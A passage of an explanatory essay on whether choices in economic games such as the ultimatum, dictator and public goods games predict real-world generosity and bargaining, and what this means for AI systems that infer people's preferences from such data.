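A well-run experiment can show that a feature matters, but the size of its effect may depend on the rest of the experiment. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one of two games with either a human or an AI partner. In both games, a player who cooperates can be exploited. Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Applying the American result to Japan would wrongly predict less cooperation with AI partners there.

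Even the direction of an effect can vary between studies of the same game. Levitt and List cite a review of 15 studies that compared two versions of a repeated public goods game. In one version players keep the same partners, and in the other they get new ones every round. Five studies found more cooperation with new partners, six found more with the same partners, and four found no difference.

There is also no standard way to correct laboratory results for other settings. Laboratory experiments probably overstate generosity towards strangers in anonymous financial markets, where the sums are large and nobody is watching. But people may behave better in front of their children or on television than in front of an experimenter, and Levitt and List expect much more altruism among relatives and close friends than among strangers in a laboratory. Experiments can show that k depends on who is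 watching, but predicting Sam's gift at an office collection requires the value of k at the office, which the laboratory cannot supply.

Levitt and List think a laboratory estimate is better than none if a model can indicate the direction and rough size of the estimate's bias. Experiments that change one feature are good for finding the direction of a bias, but measuring its size in a target setting usually requires observations from that setting or one very like it.

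### Telling people that an AI will learn from them

People may choose differently when they know that an AI system will learn from their choices, a feature of preference inference that Levitt and List did not consider. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers presented half of the offers as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. They told 110 of the participants that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

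Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 cost them at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every offer of $3 or less gave up only five cents on average. The later session paid 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would be worth another 45 cents. A selfish person could therefore profit from training the AI to be fair.

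A second experiment tested that explanation by adding a group whose answers would train an AI that only *other* people would face. The table shows how much less often the training groups accepted offers of $1 to $3. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants vary, and are estimated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Experiment | Whom the AI would face | Training group | Control group | Drop in acceptance of $1–$3 offers |
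|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 110 people | 103 people | 0.36 |
| 2 | The participant | 127 people | 101 people | 0.62 |
| 2 | Other people | 107 people | 101 people | 0.69 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The two training groups in the second experiment did not differ detectably, so the hope of personal gain does not seem to be necessary. Both groups also accepted fewer offers of $4 to $6 than the control group, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4. That did not happen in the first experiment.

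Treiman and colleagues found that participants treated offers from the AI and from people alike. They suggest that the human partners, shown only as a silhouette on a screen, may not have seemed real enough to provoke anger. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people made choices that led to lower payoffs in all five of its games when their partner was an AI.

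In every round, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam to remind them that the AI was learning, but the control group did not. Pictures of eyes can make people give more in dictator games, so some of the effect may come from a feeling of being watched. A control group that saw the webcam but heard nothing about training would have separated the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that the AI was learning.

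*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that this time their answers would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour, which the researchers conclude had become a habit.

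Other research suggests that people can learn to reject unequal offers. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (2025) tested ultimatum responders before and after they learned another person's preferences about fairness, and concluded that an aversion to inequality can be taught. If so, collecting training data may change the preferences a developer is trying to measure.

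### Distorted data, or a request to the AI

Treiman and colleagues mostly treat the change as a bias in the data, which is reasonable if the AI's job is to predict or imitate what people normally do. Suppose Ruth is offered £2 out of £10, and she rejects it 40% of the time in ordinary play but 60% of the time when she is training an AI. Under the logistic rule, her envy weight in Fehr and Schmidt's model is 0.27 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The model favours rejecting £2 when the weight is above 1/3, so a system fitted to her ordinary choices would accept the offer on her behalf, and one fitted to her training choices would refuse it.

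But Ruth may have been telling the AI how she wants it to behave. In the 2023 experiments, the AI was going to make offers, and a responder can only tell a proposer that an offer is too low by rejecting it. She could consistently take £2 from a stranger because it is better than nothing and still want an AI that deals with thousands of people to offer them half. If so, her training choices are the better guide to what the AI should offer. The participants who trained an AI for others fit this explanation well, since they gave up money to train a system they would never face. But the sums were tiny, and the participants may have hoped that other people were doing the same for them.

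The change in behaviour after training is harder to explain as a request, because someone who rejects low offers only to teach an AI should stop when no AI is learning. Training may have made some participants think about fairness and change their minds, but habit is a simpler explanation. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told Washington University in St. Louis that the team had not asked participants about their motives. He thought the experiment might have brought out participants' natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking much about the consequences.

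In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would make offers to this AI in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn them more money immediately, and also in the later session, because they could keep more if the AI had learned to accept low offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation, and describe it as people embedding their biases in the AI. But someone who had deliberated and wanted the AI to reject unfair offers would have made the same choices.

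The latest follow-up gives some support to the idea that people deliberately teach the AI. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) offered some participants information about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to the training, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment found similar changes with short and long versions of the text. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. If the pattern holds in ordinary products, a dataset collected after a consent notice will combine data from a minority of users who are trying to teach the system with data from a majority who are behaving as usual.

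How a rejection changes the AI's behaviour also depends on how the AI learns, which the 2023 experiments did not tell participants. An AI that tries to maximise its own earnings will learn from rejections to make higher offers, while one that copies the participant will learn to reject low offers. Treiman and colleagues propose testing whether people respond differently when told how the AI will use their choices. Researchers could also ask participants what the AI should offer. If their answers matched the choices they made when told they were training the AI, a developer could use those choices to decide what the AI should offer, and use choices made without any mention of training to predict which offers people would accept.

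## The same people in the laboratory and in everyday situations

Experiments that change one feature of a game compare groups of people. An AI system that infers one person's preferences from that person's own choices also relies on the people who are generous in a game being the generous ones outside it. Researchers measure this with the lab-field correlation, which compares the same people's choices in an experiment with their behaviour outside it. The correlation is 1 if the game perfectly predicts differences between people, and 0 if it doesn't help predict them. Its square is the share of those differences that the game accounts for, so if the correlation is 0.5, the game accounts for a quarter of them.

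### Seven games and five staged situations

In the summer of 2012, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, and asked them to come to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants rated in a questionnaire how often they had done each of 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to a charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven versions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, once each and never with the same person twice. On the third day, they chose between consumer products, a task unrelated to generosity.

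The researchers then paid everyone £30, including coins as small as 20p, and let people out about three minutes apart. Outside, each person faced one of five situations designed to look like ordinary encounters. A research assistant asked for help carrying two bulky but light boxes to the basement, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for one of three causes.

| Situation | People | Helped or gave | Correlation with dictator gift | Correlation with public goods contribution |
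|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying boxes | 50 | 88% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Lending a phone | 44 | 70% | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The games produced eight kinds of decision, which makes 40 lab-field correlations across the five situations. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one was statistically significant, and none were after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, about two of 40 tests would reach significance by chance. The one significant correlation, 0.54, was between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gift to the children's charity. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think it is probably spurious, since there is no reason why trust should predict that donation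 better than the dictator game does.

Any single correlation in the table is weak evidence, because each person faced only one situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and for some decisions only half the participants had played the relevant role. The 40 correlations are more informative together. In the 2015 working paper, they average about 0.06, and 15 are negative. The five for the dictator game average zero. These results are consistent with a weak link between games and everyday kindness but make a strong one very unlikely.

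Participants who gave more as dictators also tended to make higher offers in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.48) and to return more money in the trust game (0.50). However, no game correlated above 0.20 with past good deeds in the questionnaire. Comparing the games only with each other would therefore have suggested a stable trait that the questionnaire did little to support.

### Earlier studies and Camerer's reply

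The study's published version (2019) adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. In that meta-analysis, 39.7% of the reported lab-field correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

Earlier studies may overstate the link between how people behave in laboratory games and how they behave in everyday situations. Most compared one game with one behaviour, and researchers are more likely to write up a link than the absence of one. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's working paper tabulates 27 studies, of which eight found a link, five found none, and 14 had mixed or weak results.

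Some of the positive cases come from people who face a version of the game at work. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied 114 fishermen who shared a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Fishermen can cut larger holes in their shrimp traps or use nets with a wider mesh, which lets young animals escape and leaves more for everyone later. Those who contributed more in a public goods game tended to have larger holes in their traps and wider mesh in their nets. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) compared 49 groups that managed common forests. Groups with more members who cooperated in a game when others did tended to do more to look after their forest.

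Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) used the same kind of recipient in the laboratory and in everyday life. Students at the University of Zurich, 99 in one group and 83 in another, divided money with a social fund or a charity. They compared these gifts with the students' real donations to two university funds for students in financial difficulty and foreign students. They found only a weak link, and only in the charity version.

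People's choices in a game do not always match their everyday behaviour, even when the two situations are similar. Maarten Voors and colleagues (2012) had 453 villagers in Sierra Leone play a public goods game and found no correlation between their contributions in the game and a survey measure of their contributions to a village project fund, which is also a public good. Dean Karlan (2005) studied 864 women in a Peruvian village banking programme. Women who returned more money in a trust game were better at repaying their loans, but women who sent more money were worse at repaying them. This may be because sending money to a stranger is a gamble as well as a sign of trust.

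In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, the economist Colin Camerer argued that laboratory results generally carry over when experimenters deliberately match the laboratory to the field setting. He also wrote that most experimental economists agree that external validity is not especially important. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez reject this second claim because, in their experience, few experimenters would be comfortable with the idea that they only study how people play games. The results from the fishermen fit Camerer's first claim and those from the villagers in Sierra Leone do not, but these studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show whether matching makes results carry over.

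### Making a game more like a street collection

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested matching directly with 440 people from a university in Barcelona. They used four dictator games, each with one more feature of a charity collection than the one before. A few days later, the participants returned for an unrelated session and received €15 in notes and coins. To leave, they had to cross a campus square where a woman with a bucket asked them to donate to a well-known charity. A few weeks after that, they got an email about volunteering from an address with no visible connection to the experiment. The researchers scored interest in volunteering from 0 to 4 based on what people clicked.

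| Game | Recipient | Source of the €5 | How people give | Correlation with street donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another participant | Windfall | On a computer | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | A medical charity | Windfall | On a computer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | The same charity | Earned by typing | On a computer | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 4 | The same charity | Earned by typing | To a collector at the laboratory door | 0.65 | 0.03 |

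Changing the recipient to a charity did not help. When the money was a windfall, people who would give nothing on the square still gave the charity an average of €1.96 out of €5, so their choices in the game did not distinguish them from real donors. When participants had to earn the money, the share who gave nothing rose from 15% to 47%, close to the proportion on the square, and the correlation rose by 0.40. Adding a collector at the door raised it by another 0.07, which could be due to chance.

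Earning the money may not have this effect in every game. The researchers added the features in a fixed order, so earned money might matter only when the recipient is a charity. Games 3 and 4 also had different players from games 1 and 2, though donations on the square were similar in all three groups of players. Donations were also similar among people who had not played any game, so playing did not seem to change what people gave later.

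Everyone in Game 4 knew they were taking part in an experiment, and the correlation still reached 0.65. Knowing about a study may raise or lower how much people give, as the experiments at bus stops and card shows suggest, without changing who gives more than whom. But Game 4 is very similar to the everyday situation. A few days apart, two women with buckets ask the same person for money for similar charities, in nearly the same words. A correlation of 0.65 is about what one might expect from measuring the same behaviour twice, and is probably close to the highest any game could reach here.

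None of this made the games better at predicting interest in volunteering. The correlations for Games 3 and 4 were close to zero, though with about 100 people per game they are not clearly lower than those for the first two games. Among 366 people, the amount they actually donated on the square also had almost no correlation with their interest in volunteering (0.02).

That figure limits how much a general trait of generosity could explain. If the two behaviours had only that trait in common, its correlation with donating multiplied by its correlation with volunteering would equal 0.02, so it could not correlate above 0.14 with both. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation between the two behaviours might be as high as 0.12, which would raise the limit to about 0.35. Clicking a link in an email is also a crude measure of wanting to volunteer, and more than 60% of participants never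 clicked.

An assistant that handles donation requests could therefore learn a good deal from asking its user to donate earned money to a charity, but it should not use the answer to decide whether the user wants to hear about volunteering. A personality test would not be much better. Wang and Navarro-Martinez also gave participants questionnaires on empathy and personality, and every scale's correlation with street donations was between −0.13 and 0.13. The ordinary dictator game predicts a single donation fairly well by comparison.

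### Correcting for measurement error

A low correlation may mean only that the measurements are noisy. Someone's gift in a dictator game depends partly on their mood and on how carefully they read the instructions. Whether they put a coin in a bucket depends partly on whether they are late for a class. If these errors are independent of each other and of what people want, then

r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

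Here r_true is the correlation between the person's stable tendencies in the two situations, and rel_x and rel_y are the test-retest reliabilities of the game and of the field behaviour. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the square root of their product is 0.5, and the average lab-field correlation of 0.14 becomes 0.28. If both are 0.25, it becomes 0.56. If the reliabilities are assumed rather than measured, the formula can therefore turn a weak correlation into a fairly strong one.

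If Game 4 and the street collection in the Barcelona experiment count as two measurements of the same behaviour, the reliability of a single donation is roughly 0.65. Assuming the ordinary dictator game is equally reliable, correcting for noise raises its correlation with street donations from 0.21 to 0.32. If the game's reliability is only 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.37. Both are well below Game 4's uncorrected correlation of 0.65. Noise seems to explain some of the gap between the two games, but giving windfall money to another student also appears to measure something different from giving earned money to charity.

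Researchers can reduce noise by averaging over many choices. *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022) compares using a single game to giving an exam with one multiple-choice question. In one study it reviews, people played five games in which cooperation helps the group but can leave the player worse off. On average, a choice in one game correlated at 0.31 with a choice in another, and at 0.14 with questionnaires about traits such as honesty and concern for others. When the researchers combined all five games, the correlation with the questionnaires rose to 0.21.

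The size of this gain follows from the correlations among the games. Averaging k games that correlate with each other at r multiplies their correlation with anything else by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With five games and r = 0.31, the multiplier is 1.49, which would raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.21. As the number of games grows, the multiplier approaches 1/√0.31, or about 1.8, so even a hundred games of this kind would leave the correlation with these questionnaires at about 0.25. The formula gives the same gain whether the games correlate weakly because people answer carelessly or because each game brings out a different motive, so a rise after averaging does not show that noise caused the low correlation.

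Everyday behaviour is also easier to predict when it is averaged. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had people reconstruct their days for two weeks and list what they had done for others. The same people played three games on seven occasions. Their choices in the games correlated weakly with any single good deed, but predicted good deeds much better as the researchers combined more deeds and more rounds. This fits an old finding in psychology that personality traits predict a person's average behaviour better than any particular act.

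How much this should reassure a developer depends on what the AI system has to do. If Ana misses a collection because she is late, her empty bucket is a poor measure of what she wants, and a system that acts on her preferences does not need to predict it. Noise in the field behaviour is then a flaw in the test. But noise in the game affects the system itself, because its only data are the choices Ana made. In the example with reliabilities of 0.5, her choice in one game correlates at about 0.20 with her stable tendency outside the laboratory, and repeating the game can raise that to 0.28 at most. Averaging over different good deeds measures something else, a general inclination to help, and the system cannot infer from this which charities she would support or how much she would give.

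### Wanting to give and being able to

People's behaviour outside the laboratory depends on their money, time and obligations as well as on what they want. The anthropologist Anne Pisor and colleagues argue in *Preferences and constraints* (2020) that this is a reason to use games, because a well-designed game can reveal preferences that are hard to see in everyday behaviour. In the earlier invented example, Dan gave the most in the laboratory and the least to the office collection. If he supports three children on a small salary, the two gifts may come from the same concern for others. His laboratory gift would then be a better guide to what he would do after a pay rise than his office gift.

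The staged situations partly test this explanation. All the participants in London and Barcelona had just received the same sum in notes and coins, so nobody lacked the cash to donate, and the ordinary dictator game still predicted little. But a student who is behind with the rent needs the £30 more than one whose parents pay the bills, and Wang and Navarro-Martinez collected information on age, gender, studies and citizenship, but not income. Different constraints may also help to explain why donating and volunteering were unrelated, since a person can have spare money and no spare time. Constraints are a less convincing explanation for who clicked a link to find out more.

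The rules of a situation can constrain people as well. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2025), discusses ultimatum games in which several responders compete for the same offer. Suppose Ruth, who would normally reject £2 out of £10 because she dislikes being behind, has a rival who would accept it. If she accepts and gets the money, she is £6 behind the proposer. If she refuses, the rival takes the £2, the proposer keeps £8, and Ruth is £8 behind with nothing. She now does best to accept, though she dislikes inequality as much as before. In experiments with competing responders, proposers make much less equal offers and responders reject far fewer of them. Fehr and Charness conclude that selfish-looking behaviour in some settings is compatible with widespread social preferences.

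A choice model can allow for such constraints if researchers measure them. Income, free time and the number of competitors are easier to observe than the biases in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The danger is that researchers will add constraints only after a prediction fails, because an analyst who looks long enough can find one to explain any mismatch. A fairer test would be to record what Dan gives in a game, wait until his salary rises, and see whether his gifts at the office move towards the amount the game implied.

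Fehr and Charness are more positive about the agreement between laboratory and field than Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez are. They report similar findings in both settings on how unequal pay affects morale at work, why employees resist wage cuts, and what leads people to cooperate or to support redistribution. Both reviews can be right, because findings about wage cuts concern the direction of an effect, while a lab-field correlation concerns whether individuals rank similarly in both settings. A company could use the wage-cut findings to predict how its staff will react to a cut, but a personal assistant that learns its user's attitude to fairness from a few games needs the differences between individuals in those games to hold in everyday situations too.

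### The settings researchers expect games to match

Defenders of the games can also reasonably say that nobody designed them to predict who carries boxes. But Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that this defence can easily protect a game from any evidence. Researchers can dismiss the lack of a correlation by saying that the game was never about that behaviour, and can make up an analogy to explain any correlation they do find. Economists have compared these games with fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering books in a library.

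Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore examined what researchers expect the games to predict. They read 52 papers from leading economics journals that used the four standard games without any field data, and found that 34 (65%) named at least one real setting to which the results might apply. They then used ChatGPT-4o to check 433 papers from six other journals, and it found such a claim in 88%. The model seems to identify such claims more readily than people do. When Navarro-Martinez and Pirla tried it on the leading journals, it selected a partly different set of 52 papers and found claims in 87% of them.

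Finally, 89 people on the mailing list of a society for experimental economists rated how closely behaviour in 22 kinds of setting should relate to behaviour in the games. The researchers added two more settings, saving for retirement and avoiding financial information, which they thought had little to do with the games. The respondents rated those two lowest, which suggests they took the task seriously.

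Charity is one of the settings that researchers most often connect with the dictator game. Among papers that used the game and named a real setting, 28% mentioned charity in the set that people read and 22% in the larger set. Yet behaviour in the game correlated at −0.25 and 0.20 with donations to the two charities in London, and at 0.21 with the street collection in Barcelona. These results therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that researchers chose the wrong behaviour. That objection is more plausible for the boxes and the phone, because the closest category in the guide, "social and household interactions", covers things as varied as gossip and splitting a restaurant bill.

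The guide records what experts expect, and experts can be wrong. It lets researchers choose a setting before they see the data and accept the result either way. They still have much to test. In the larger set, 20% of the papers with public goods games mentioned environmental policy, and 35% of those with ultimatum games mentioned negotiations. The surveyed economists also ranked negotiations among the five settings closest to the games, but neither the London nor the Barcelona study had its participants negotiate.

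## Bargaining in markets and in different societies

In the ultimatum game, both players know how much there is to divide, and there is only one offer. In most real negotiations, the buyer and seller can make counteroffers. The buyer has a highest acceptable price and the seller a lowest, but neither knows the other's. Two people who would both gain from a deal may therefore fail to reach one, even if neither cares about fairness.

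### Haggling on eBay and elsewhere

Some sellers on eBay let buyers offer less than the list price. The seller then has 48 hours to accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and each side can make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied over 25 million of these listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know what the item is worth to the other. The rest took longer or broke down.

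A failed negotiation on eBay reveals less about preferences than a rejection in the ultimatum game. When Ruth rejects £2, she gives up money she could certainly have had, so something other than money must have influenced her. A buyer who abandons a negotiation on eBay may have found the same item cheaper elsewhere, or the seller's lowest price may have been more than the buyer was willing to pay.

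Backus and colleagues also found that buyers and sellers like to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If a seller asks $100 and the buyer offers $60, the seller often replies with $80. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, looked for this pattern in seven settings, including eBay. For each counteroffer they calculated how far the person had moved towards the other side:

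γ = (new offer − own previous offer) / (other side's last offer − own previous offer)

γ is 0 for someone who refuses to move and 1 for someone who gives in completely. The seller who comes down from $100 to $80 has a γ of (80 − 100)/(60 − 100), or 0.5. The table covers only negotiations with at least three offers, counting eBay list prices as first offers.

| Setting | Negotiations | Ended in agreement | Average γ of the third offer |
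|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, between US businesses | 21,734 | 59% | 0.39 |
| Injury claims against a US insurer | 74,356 | 94% | 0.29 |
| Street bargaining on a Spanish TV show | 204 | 91% | 0.32 |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur, India | 2,058 | 39% | 0.28 |
| Houses in Colorado | 176 | 73% | 0.71 |
| Import tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 8% | 0.44 |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 29% | 0.42 |

People usually moved less than halfway, but in every setting offers clustered at the halfway point (0.5). The evidence from houses and tariffs is weaker. Home sellers rarely made counteroffers, so Keniston and colleagues measured whether a buyer's second offer was halfway between their first offer and the list price. For tariffs, they treated zero and the existing tariff as the first two offers, whether or not a country had proposed them.

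Splitting the difference resembles the equal splits common in ultimatum games, but it does not divide the gains equally. Suppose the seller would have accepted $50 and the buyer would have paid $84. A sale at $80 leaves the seller $30 better off and the buyer only $4. They would have to agree on $67 to share the gains equally, and neither knows enough to work that out.

In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021) had participants bargain over several issues at once. Successful negotiations tended to involve alternating offers that split the difference between the two latest demands, although nobody had told participants to bargain that way. Rickshaw drivers who did not know they were being studied also split the difference, which makes it one of the better examples of a pattern that holds both inside and outside the laboratory.

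### Why a seller might offer the midpoint

The seller who replies with $80 may think that meeting halfway is fair. She may be protecting her reputation with buyers, or she may halve the gap out of habit. She may also be trying to earn as much as possible without knowing the buyer's limit. Suppose she would accept no less than $60, plans to make one last offer p, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100. Her expected gain is

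(p − 60) × (100 − p)/40

which is highest at p = $80. A completely selfish seller can therefore make the same offer as a fair-minded one.

However, this calculation cannot explain the whole pattern. If the seller's minimum were $40, her best final offer would be $70. Because sellers' minimums vary, selfish offers based on this calculation should be spread out instead of clustering at the midpoint.

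Keniston and colleagues prove that selfish bargainers could also split the difference at every step because each expects the other to do so. Anyone who makes a different offer looks desperate to the other side, so nobody gains by making one. But the same model has many other solutions in which people don't split the difference. The proof also assumes patient bargainers, whose first two offers nearly coincide. In the eBay records, however, the average first counteroffer was 41% below the average list price.

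They favour a different explanation, in which people infer only cautiously from a rejection. If a buyer rejects a price of $100, the seller cannot rule out that the buyer would pay almost that much, and if the seller rejects an offer of $60, the buyer cannot rule out that the seller would accept only slightly more. If both treat the range from $60 to $100 as the amount they are dividing, $80 seems fair to both.

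The records contain some evidence of a shared convention. People are more likely to accept an offer that splits the difference than one slightly better for them. In this example, buyers would accept $80 more often than $79, although someone who cared only about the price would prefer $79. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), the published version of the study, adds that the other side is less likely to walk away after such an offer. But these offers were not randomly assigned. Sellers who offer exactly half may differ from those who offer slightly more, or buyers may take an even split as a sign that the seller will go no lower.

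As with Ruth's rejected £2, what an AI system should do for the seller depends on why she meets the buyer halfway. If she values meeting halfway, the system should do so even when it could get her a higher price. If she does it only because she lacks a good estimate of the buyer's limit, a system that has one should use it.

Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by controlling what each side knows. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes an ultimatum game in which the buyer knows what the item is worth and the seller knows what it costs. The experimenters varied whether each side also knew the other's figure. Outcomes were more unequal when one side did not know how much there was to divide, and more unequal still when neither did. In markets, usually neither side knows this, so a fairness weight estimated from an ordinary ultimatum game will probably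 overstate how equally people divide the gains.

### Sports-card dealers and their reputations

Reputation is easier to study when the experimenter knows which sellers expect to see a buyer again, as in the experiment with sports-card dealers in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2005). Buyers offered either $20 or $65 for a particular baseball card, asking for high quality at $20 and the highest quality at $65. List roughly estimated that a top-grade copy cost a dealer $50 and a copy four grades lower only $4. A professional company later graded every card.

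In the laboratory, 30 dealers each met one buyer for each sum of money offered, and they gave better cards for more money. List also tested 50 dealers at their own tables without their knowledge. Among these, only local dealers, who were likely to meet the buyer again, gave better cards for more money.

Local dealers might simply have been more generous. List tested this with tickets to famous baseball games, which no company graded until June 2003. One company had announced that April that it would start grading them.

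| Goods and period | Purchases | Local dealers gave better quality for more money | Non-local dealers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, with grading available | 100 | Yes | No |
| Tickets, before the announcement | 60 | No | No |
| Tickets, after the announcement but before grading began | 54 | Yes | No |
| Tickets, with grading available | 36 | Yes | No |

A local dealer who wanted to repay a generous buyer had the same reason to do so before April as after. The April announcement meant that a buyer would be able to find out how good the ticket was. Local dealers were already giving better tickets for more money before the grading company published its criteria in June, so the change probably did not come from dealers learning how to judge tickets. Reputation therefore explains the change better than kindness does.

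The samples are small, especially in the last period, when the 36 purchases came from 18 dealers of both kinds, so a modest relationship among non-local dealers could easily have gone undetected. The contrast with the laboratory also has more than one possible explanation. Dealers there knew that the experimenter could check every card, and List notes that they may have been protecting their reputation with him. If so, someone who fitted a model of social preferences to the laboratory sales would mistake a dealer's concern about being caught for concern about the buyer.

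### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all early participants in bargaining games were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. Players divided a sum worth one or two days' wages, and most played anonymously.

Proposers in every society studied offered far more than the smallest possible amount. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the total across groups, compared with about 44% in industrial societies.

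| Group | Average offer | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Families work almost entirely on their own |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly and for fear of gossip |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | Accepting a gift puts a person in debt to the giver |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | Villagers contribute to shared projects such as schools |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | Hunters leave their catch for the whole camp to share |
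| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | Crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together |

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gained from working together outside the family and how much they relied on markets in daily life. Average offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for 68% of the variation between groups. This relationship is strong, but it comes from fewer than 20 groups and depends on the researchers' own rankings. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers. Knowing how a society makes its living may therefore help an analyst estimate its average offer, but not which members will offer more.

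Responders varied even more. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, though nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as low ones.

These last rejections make little sense in Fehr and Schmidt's model. A responder who is offered 6 out of 10 is 2 ahead, so accepting has a utility of 6 − 2β. Rejecting is better only if the guilt weight β is above 3, but even someone with a weight just above 1 would throw away their own money to reduce their lead. Henrich and colleagues give a more plausible explanation. In these societies, someone who accepts a large gift may have to repay it whenever and however the giver chooses, so people often refuse gifts they did not ask for.

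More generally, they suggest that participants faced with an unfamiliar game looked for a similar situation in their own lives and acted as they would in it. The Orma soon named the public goods game after the *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money on average. On this account, a game reveals something about everyday behaviour, but an analyst has to know which situation the players had in mind. A model built on the assumption that everyone interprets the game the same way will infer some players' preferences wrongly, however many choices it is trained on.

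Differences in how the researchers ran the games could also have produced some of the variation. Henrich and colleagues doubt this, because the teams used identical protocols and found no experimenter effects where they could test for them.

### Students, online workers and the general public

Most data for preference inference come from less varied groups. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) compared students with a representative sample and with workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that supplied participants for the kidney survey. Correlations between different behaviours were similar in all three groups, but average behaviour differed. Students tended to be at one end of the range, so their average can serve as a bound on other groups' behaviour but not as an estimate of it. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that the choice of participants matters if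 a researcher needs the actual value of someone's discount rate. A system that acts on fitted preferences usually needs such values.

The non-students' answers were also noisier, so an analyst who assumes the same noise level for every group will mistake less careful answers for weaker preferences.

In further laboratory experiments, Snowberg and Yariv found no sign that being observed changed people's choices. This is some evidence that small changes in scrutiny don't affect behaviour, but laboratory participants know they are in a study, unlike List's dealers at the show.

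Online samples can also leave out the people a decision affects. According to Snowberg and Yariv's online appendix, only 1% of their Mechanical Turk workers were 65 or older, against 13% of the representative sample. If the kidney survey drew a similar group, about three of its 289 respondents were close in age to the 70-year-old patients they were judging. Reweighting by age would have made those three represent everyone 65 or older.

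## Hypothetical choices compared with real ones

People who took the kidney survey knew that their answers would not affect whether any patient lived or died. Researchers can rarely give people real life-and-death choices, so much of the data on people's moral values comes from hypothetical ones. One of the largest of these datasets is about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its website showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing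 the road legally.

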